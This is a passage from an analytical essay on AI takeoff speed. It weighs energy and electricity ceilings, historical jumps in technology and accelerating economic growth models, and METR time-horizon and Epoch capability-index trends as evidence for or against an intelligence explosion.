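Dettmers is pessimistic about this because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. He also thinks any definition of AGI should include physical tasks, since these make up the largest part of the economy. That definition makes the title of his essay less relevant to takeoff than it appears. A system that did all AI software research but could not repair a machine would not meet his definition, yet it could still drive a software feedback loop.

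Adoption can be slow even for purely digital work. In a January 2026 post, Dettmers describes spending more than 100 hours building an AI system to handle his email. When he timed it against ordinary Gmail, Gmail was faster. He could sort a message himself in about five seconds, and an AI-written draft took 10 to 30 seconds to find and read, plus about a minute to edit. This is one person's experience with one tool, but it shows how human checking can cancel the gains from automation. This delay disappears if people trust the system enough to stop checking, which would depend on its reliability.

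### Energy and waste heat

Energy gives the clearest limit on the final level. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could grow at a constant rate before reaching various ceilings. For a ceiling on annual energy use, the time is:

t = ln(ceiling ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate

Because of the logarithm, a vastly larger ceiling allows only a little more time. Their formulas give these results, starting from present world energy use of 633 exajoules a year:

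| Ceiling | Size | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600 times present use | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat brings Earth to 100°C | 22,000 times present use | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans | 25 billion years of present use | 1,900 | 680 | 150 |
| Total output of the Sun | 19 trillion times present use | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |

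The 15% column is misleading as a forecast for AI. Nachtrieb and Smith take the rate from recent growth in data centres' electricity use but apply it to all the world's energy. Electricity is about a fifth of that energy, and by their figures data centres use 1.5% of the electricity. Starting from data centres' share instead adds about 40 years, so AI's own waste heat would reach the ceiling in a little over a century.

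Boiling, however, is far too high a limit. By the same radiation law, a roughly 250-fold rise in energy use would warm Earth's surface by three degrees from its present average of about 15°C. At 15% growth in total energy use, this would take about 37 years. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would bring the warming sooner.

Zhu and Zhu also expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. They distinguish fossil and nuclear energy, which add heat to the planet, from solar and wind power, which redirect energy that has already arrived from the Sun. Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from Earth, but a vacuum insulates well, so large ones would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

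They nevertheless oppose halting AI's growth, because they think AI could save more energy than it uses. For example, it could plan better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. But they warn that people may use the savings to expand production, which would push energy use back up. Their curves illustrate these possibilities but aren't based on measurements. Human energy use is now only about one six-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so waste heat is unlikely to be the main limit on AI in the near future.

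Electricity supply would limit growth much sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of world electricity at 1.5% in 2024, although the chart they use covers all data centres. Reaching 100% would take a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, so if data centres' electricity use doubled every year from 2024, it would equal the world's present generation in about 2030. At 15% growth a year, it would take 28 years.

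Generating more electricity doesn't help much at these speeds. World generation has recently grown by 2.9% a year, which doubles it in 24 years, and one doubling of supply allows only one more doubling of use beyond the six. More efficient chips help more. If computing power doubled every year while its energy efficiency doubled every two years, electricity use would double every two years, and the six doublings would take 12 years.

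This ceiling counts against endless exponential growth as much as against singularities. A steady exponential reaches it later than an accelerating curve but cannot pass it either. Growth would probably slow before reaching the ceiling. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves mention rising electricity prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training text as possible causes.

### Whether a takeoff fits below the ceilings

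People who use singular models claim only that the models fit over a finite range, so they can accept all these ceilings. The important question is then whether AI could become vastly more capable before the missing physical terms begin to matter.

Davidson's best guess is that full automation of cognitive tasks requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as partial automation. Suppose data centres expand until they use a tenth of the world's present electricity, which is 6.7 times their share in 2024, and developers also achieve the tenfold efficiency gain that Fu expects. If the largest training run keeps its share of all computing power, its compute would increase 67-fold. Better algorithms and more efficient chips would have to supply the remaining factor of 150.

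The 67-fold increase more than covers a tenfold gap, the low end of Davidson's range. At the high end, a 100 million-fold gap, better algorithms and chips would have to supply another factor of 1.5 million. Even using all the world's present electricity would reduce that only to 150,000. The known limits on power therefore allow a takeoff across a small gap, but a takeoff across a very large one would depend almost entirely on better software and more efficient chips.

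## Historical evidence from technology, economic growth and evolution

Some past technologies jumped far ahead of their previous trends, and world economic growth has become much faster over thousands of years. A small biological change may also have had enormous effects in human evolution. Takeoff theorists have used all three as evidence of what AI might do.

### Jumps in past technologies

Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts looked for past cases of abrupt progress. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, it gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and searching for images of steep graphs. It then chose measures of progress that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. The final collection covered 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

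The researchers measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 130 years at the old rate. The researchers called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from an established trend.

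Ten events produced large and robust jumps. The sizes below come mainly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
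| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
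| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903 but could not compete for the Atlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Ballistic missiles had to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, so Grace thinks someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

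Other jumps depended on what people chose to build. Germany may have been able to build something like the Paris Gun for some time before it wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians. The steamship *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this jump from the start of the chain reaction in Yudkowsky's reactor analogy. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction.

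The jump may disappear if we measure cost instead of weight. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. An early nuclear weapon cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but on these figures explosive energy per dollar did not clearly improve.

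### Why there is no single base rate for jumps

Grace found that product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, were much more likely to jump than most other measures. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This suggests that one narrow ability of an AI system is more likely to jump than its overall usefulness. Only two trends concerned AI directly: chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image recognition contest. Neither contained a jump of ten years, although the contest data covered only a few years.

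The size of a jump also depends on the trend line used to measure it. AI Impacts assumed linear or exponential progress unless the data clearly showed something else. Compared with an exponential trend for the Royal Navy's largest ships, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But those ships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ships did not keep growing along that curve, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

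About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled to find jumps. Its author judged that 12 of 50 technologies had undergone a big jump and guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 8%. This sample is less biased towards jumps, but the judgements rest mostly on one person's reading of Wikipedia articles. The two percentages are also hard to compare because the first counts trends and the second counts technologies, and a broad technology such as robotics has many measures that could jump.

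Even within AI Impacts' data, the rate depends on whether we count jumps per year or per unit of progress. Each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, so a given trend would have about a 1% chance of one during a ten-year takeoff. If those ten years included a century of ordinary progress, and jumps depend on progress rather than time, the chance would be about 10%. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

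She also noticed that jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. Fifteen trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. A jump in AI might be a sign of faster progress to come, but Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Faster progress after a jump also may not last. Egyptians built five successive record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

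### Kremer and Roodman on accelerating growth

Long-run economic growth offers evidence about acceleration. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date to 2,000 years of world population data. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) recounts that they jokingly predicted an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

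In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the earlier acceleration. For most of history, people lived near subsistence, so better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer. A larger population also produced more ideas, and any number of people could use the same idea at once. Population growth therefore improved technology, which allowed population to grow faster still.

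Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that growth had risen with population. His estimate for the period up to 1960, as reported in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.22. At that value, doubling the population would multiply its growth rate by about 2.3.

Roodman uses a simple example to show how investment in technology makes growth accelerate. Suppose output equals the level of technology multiplied by the amount of labour and capital, and both start at 1. In the first generation, investment adds 1 to each, so output rises from 1 to 4. The second generation has four times as much output to invest, so it adds 4 to each. Both rise from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.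 If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

His main model treats world output as a quantity that drives its own growth but is subject to chance:

growth rate of output = s × output^B + constant + random shocks

The exponent p is 1 + B. Using output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman put B at 0.55, which makes p 1.55. Without the shocks and the constant, each doubling would take about 32% less time than the one before. The shocks represent events such as epidemics and inventions that come early or late. They make a large difference over long periods. In one simulated history starting in 10,000 BC, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000.

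When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but in the fitted model the chance of avoiding it is about 1 in 10^69. That number assumes that the equation is correct and will keep applying, so it isn't a realistic estimate of the chance that growth stays finite.

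To test the model, Roodman refitted it using only the data before each date and compared the next observation with its simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations, and he acknowledges that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Without shocks, the model predicts that world output would double between 2019 and about 2028. At a little under 3% growth a year, it would not double until the 2040s.

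### Hanson's exponential eras

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the same acceleration without a singularity. He divides history into hunting, farming and industrial eras. In each era, world output grew at a steady rate, about a hundred times that of the era before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred. He thought this weakly suggested that another era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. In his later account, output doubles every few months.

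A singular curve and a series of exponentials can both fit this history because it contains so few doublings of output. In Roodman's data, output rises about 46,000-fold in 12,000 years, which is fewer than 16 doublings. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small ripples on his graph of the singular curve, but Hanson treats them as the starts of new eras. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes post, says modern growth could come from either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode.

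The errors in Roodman's model fit Hanson's account fairly well, since a new era would bring surprisingly fast growth at first and surprisingly steady growth later. But Hanson's version with four exponentials has eight adjustable numbers (a starting level and a growth rate for each exponential), while Roodman's model has only four. We should therefore expect Hanson's to follow the data more closely even if it predicts the future no better.

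If growth followed the singular curve, it would already be much faster, so today's steady growth is evidence against that model. Steady growth is consistent with Hanson's model, in which growth stays steady until the next era becomes large enough to notice. But an endless series of such eras would also produce a singularity. If each era lasted a hundredth as long as the previous one, all the eras after the industrial era would together last only about 1% as long as it did.

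### Whether the acceleration could resume

The feedback between output and population has weakened because people in most of the world now have fewer children as they get richer. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that growth has been roughly constant since 1900. The growth models it discusses typically predict explosive growth again if AI can substitute very effectively for human workers. Output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output. This would restart the acceleration without a jump, but only if AI can replace most human labour.

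This could happen even if ideas get harder to find. In a version of Roodman's model where output pays for workers, skills and capital as well as research, constant output is unstable if Jones's β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, is below about 10. Roodman's reworking of US data from 1930 to 2015 gives a β of about 4. Because only the software improves in a software loop with fixed hardware, that loop needs β to be below λ, which is at most 1. An economy-wide loop can therefore continue even if research gets harder much faster, but it has to build physical capital.

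Roodman also ran a simulation in which growth depletes natural resources. Output took off and then collapsed. Like Ord, he thinks delays rule out infinite growth but not enormous growth. He takes the prediction of infinite growth as a sign that the economy is unstable and that the model leaves something out.

### How much the ancient figures can support

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, in 1990 dollars, by multiplying an estimated four million people by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. Before about 1800, the output series is therefore mostly a population series. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are widely used, admitted half-jokingly that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

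Gaps and errors in the early data make it hard to choose between the curves. Roodman's first two observations are 5,000 years apart, so they could not show a short burst of growth or a collapse between them. Early growth may look smooth because information is missing. Errors in the early figures also affect the estimate of B, and therefore the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

The overall acceleration is much better supported. At 3% a year, output would have grown from Roodman's first figure to his last in about 360 years, rather than the 12,000 it actually took. If the first figure were ten times too high or too low, the 360 years would change by only about 77. Average growth over most of history must therefore have been far slower than it is now, whichever curve describes the change.

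### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans is evidence for a jump without self-improvement, because early humans did not redesign their own brains. According to a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, the gap between the two species "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, much as a machine becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. If so, an AI developer might cross a similar threshold with a small change.

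Human evolution is only weak evidence about AI takeoff, because it is a single case with a strong selection effect. Only a species that had become intelligent enough could ask why it was so much more powerful than its relatives. Many other lineages may have had similar improvements in their brains without any dramatic result.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability, which raises the same measurement problem as nuclear weapons. Natural selection favoured traits that helped animals reproduce. Their ability to reproduce could have improved smoothly while a side effect, power over the environment, rose abruptly. If so, AI companies are less likely to see jumps in the abilities they are directly trying to improve than in abilities they aren't measuring.

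Another explanation relies largely on accumulated culture. Roodman suggests that before language, an innovation such as the handaxe may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants. Language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, let people pass ideas to anyone they could talk to. A small change in the brain could then have had enormous effects by allowing many people to build on one another's discoveries.

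The long delay before science fits this explanation and also supports Chollet's argument. Farming began roughly 30,000 years or more after Roodman's date for language, so even if the human brain crossed a threshold, most of the resulting power came much later. AI models already learn from human culture, so they may not get another gain of that size, but they could build on new discoveries far faster than early humans did.

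### Researchers that can be copied

Technological jumps have been uncommon, and economic growth has accelerated, but in none of these cases could the research process copy itself. Advances such as taller pyramids and better superconductors did not produce more architects or physicists. The world economy came closest, because better technology fed more potential inventors, but each of them took years to grow up and learn. If an AI system could do research, its developers could run as many copies as their hardware allowed. *A prior for technological discontinuities* acknowledges that its rates of discontinuity might apply only while humans do the research. Past frequencies are therefore a reasonable starting point for predicting progress before AI can do research, but a much weaker guide to progress afterwards.

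## Public measurements of AI capability

AI's past progress is more direct evidence about takeoff than the history of other technologies. Two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), cover enough years to show a trend. The ECI combines scores from many tests into one number per model. Both measures began to rise faster in about 2024.

### How the ECI works

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a longer period by linking 41 benchmarks through models tested on several of them. If models that do well on an old test do badly on a new one, the new test must be harder.

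Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A single calculation estimates all these values together. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 would then score 12%, 50% and 88%. Raising capability from 170 to 180 would add only 0.2 percentage points to the score, so the benchmark would be almost useless for comparing models at that level.

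Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. A change in how fast the best score rises, however, shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, and they may publish only their best results. Epoch reduces the second problem by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

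### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR calculates it in three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates instead.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%.

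Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

These percentages are averages over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

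The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions, and a program can check the result. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee two hours, though someone who already knew the project might finish it much sooner. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR agrees that models do worse on messier work. These objections affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate, because METR found different horizons but similar exponential trends in other fields. They would affect the growth rate if the gap between models' performance on tidy and messy tasks were widening.

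### The two trends

The table shows both measures for several leading models. The first four horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. The index scores are Epoch's.

| Model | Date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
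| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about a working week |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data to December 2025 and found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. With data to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Growth in the public ECI therefore sped up once, with no clear further acceleration.

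METR's time horizons also grew faster in later periods. The first three rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, and the last comes from Faisal's account of METR's November update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

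The two measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that ratio, the horizon would double about every four months at 14 or 15 points a year, and about every seven and a half months at the earlier 8 points a year.

### How uncertain the longest horizons are

METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its time horizon could be slightly longer than those tasks or much longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference between the two ends is about a year's progress at recent rates. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

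The statistical method also matters more as models approach the limit. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its calculations, lowering the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the January rate. The correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days, so the acceleration remains.

Cotra's forecasts provide a partial check on the trend, because she made them in advance. In January 2026 she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, about one working week, is roughly twice what that trend implied, though METR measured it with different tasks.

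METR published that update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

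### Whether the 2024 acceleration is real

The horizon might have grown faster because it is easier to extend over some ranges of task length than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

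The best models crossed this easy range between GPT-4 and o1. This may have inflated growth in 2024, and could help explain why the 89-day doubling time is shorter than the later figure of 3.6 months. But the easy range can't explain why models well past it have still doubled their horizons nearly twice as fast as the trend since 2019.

Part of the acceleration may also come from slow growth in 2023, since a trend that starts just after a pause can look unusually steep. At the rate since 2023, horizons would double 8.4 times in the three years from 2023 through 2025. At the rate since 2024, they would double 8.2 times in 2024 and 2025 alone. Fitted trends don't add up exactly in this way, but the comparison suggests that horizons hardly grew in 2023.

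The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence for the acceleration than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that both could share an error, because developers and testers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. If many new tests happened to suit the reasoning models that followed o1, both measures would have started rising faster together. The published trends can't rule this out, but Cotra's forecasts make it less likely that the whole acceleration is an error, since growth continued after the change.

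### Sudden rises on single tests

A debate about jumps on individual tests began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper described tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models did little better than chance while larger ones did far better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted these abilities.

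In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. Its score rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. Steady improvement in accuracy per digit therefore looks like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

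The reply shows that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. The jump in score can still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. The ECI accounts for this by modelling scores as S-shaped curves of capability, so scores can rise very quickly while capability rises steadily.

A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026. The player has to work out the rules, and people can solve every game. The best model scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. At its trend rate, the ECI would rise only 7 or 8 points over the same six months.

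In log-odds, the scale on which the ECI's curves are straight lines, the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose at a nearly constant rate, by about 1.1 units a month from March to July and about 1.0 a month from July to September. But for a gain of 7 or 8 ECI points to produce this rise, the benchmark's curve would need to be at least three times as steep as the one in the earlier example. Either ARC-AGI-3 separates models over an unusually narrow range of ability, or AI improved much faster at these games than at other tasks.

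The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing what the model remembers. In log-odds, the difference between the two scores is larger than the improvement from March to September. An apparent jump between two models could therefore come from a change of harness.

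AI models' hacking ability has also grown unusually fast. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models exceeded its earlier trend on cyber tasks. This is evidence of faster growth in one field, but results a little above a trend are far from a jump worth many years of progress.

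A larger departure from trend occurred on questions that a model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the 50% horizon on such questions had doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. Using data to April 2026, the researchers had made a median forecast that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028.

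By Grace's measure, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is a jump of about two to four years, smaller than the ten-year jumps AI Impacts counted in other technologies. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the test questions, and the plausible range runs from eight minutes to an hour. But AISI's separate estimate, for mathematics alone, was 30 minutes. This is the clearest jump here, and it occurred on a narrow measure, where AI Impacts' history suggests jumps are more likely.

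### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a step or a bend

A single model above the trend could mark a step or a bend. Later models follow a higher line parallel to the old one after a step, but rise further and further above the old line after a bend. The first point looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires results from later models.

The AI newsletter thezvi rejects the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had not changed. That view could be argued from public models alone, but the newsletter concludes that it no longer holds once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which feature in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

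A small step in spring 2026 and a slight bend in the trend would both fit the public ECI and OpenAI's internal version of it. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best public score rose 17 points in 13 months, compared with about 15 at Epoch's rate. The extra 2 points are less than two months of progress. The internal index has risen slightly faster since August 2025, at 16.4 points a year, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

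### Different growth rates on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate progress on real tasks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though Astra's horizon on METR's tests was about a working week.

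This is a large gap in level, but the growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. If we fit METR's type of curve to these figures, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months. The growth rates differ because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve.

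The 80% figures are rough because they lie well outside the range of the data. They support Naam's claim about highly reliable work, but the 50% figures are fairly close to METR's trend. On METR's own tests, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which could affect both growth rates.

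### Why the choice of scale matters

Even with perfect data, whether progress counts as linear or exponential can depend on the unit. Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by 78% every year, which is exponential growth.

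The ECI works similarly. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so a straight line on the ECI can describe the same progress as an exponential rise in time horizons. Epoch says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing comes from the statistical model, as it does with IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 85 to 100. A bend in the curve might therefore disappear on a different but equally reasonable scale.

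A singularity is hard to remove by changing the scale of measurement. Ord shows that if a quantity passes every finite value by some date, its logarithm does too. Only a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, would stay finite.

Time horizons have the reverse problem. Like the average time between mistakes, a time horizon can become infinite just because a model is fully reliable on one type of task, even if the model is still poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas. Ord therefore thinks time horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion.

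### Which predictions the trends can separate

The record on broad measures so far counts against a large jump. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the pre-April 2024 rate would add about 80 points to the ECI at once, whereas the ECI rose 41 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This is only weak evidence against a future jump, because the trend could look ordinary until Yudkowsky's missing discovery is made.

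It is much harder to tell from the trends whether growth is exponential or follows a singular curve, such as a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The faster growth in METR's later data weakens this result, and a new comparison would have to allow for the change in tasks.

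To see how much data such a comparison needs, suppose one time horizon doubles every four months. Another starts at the same rate, but each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, so it becomes infinite after 6.6 years.

| Years since start | Growth with constant doublings | Growth with shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2-fold | 9.3-fold |
| 2 | 68-fold | 134-fold |
| 3 | 560-fold | 3,800-fold |

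After one year the two horizons differ by 13%, which is far too little to detect when the confidence interval for one model spans a factor of 12. After three years they differ by a factor of 6.7. That is still smaller than the interval for one model, but combining measurements of many models would narrow the uncertainty.

A limit on growth is equally hard to see in advance. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its horizons over time because it has found no sign of a slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks exponential. Without a visible slowdown, very small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The ECI's steady rate of growth since 2024 fits both a simple exponential and a physics-grounded model in which the feedback loop has already reached its minimum time. Telling these apart requires data on chips, experiments and generation times, which neither measure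 includes.

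## Evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research

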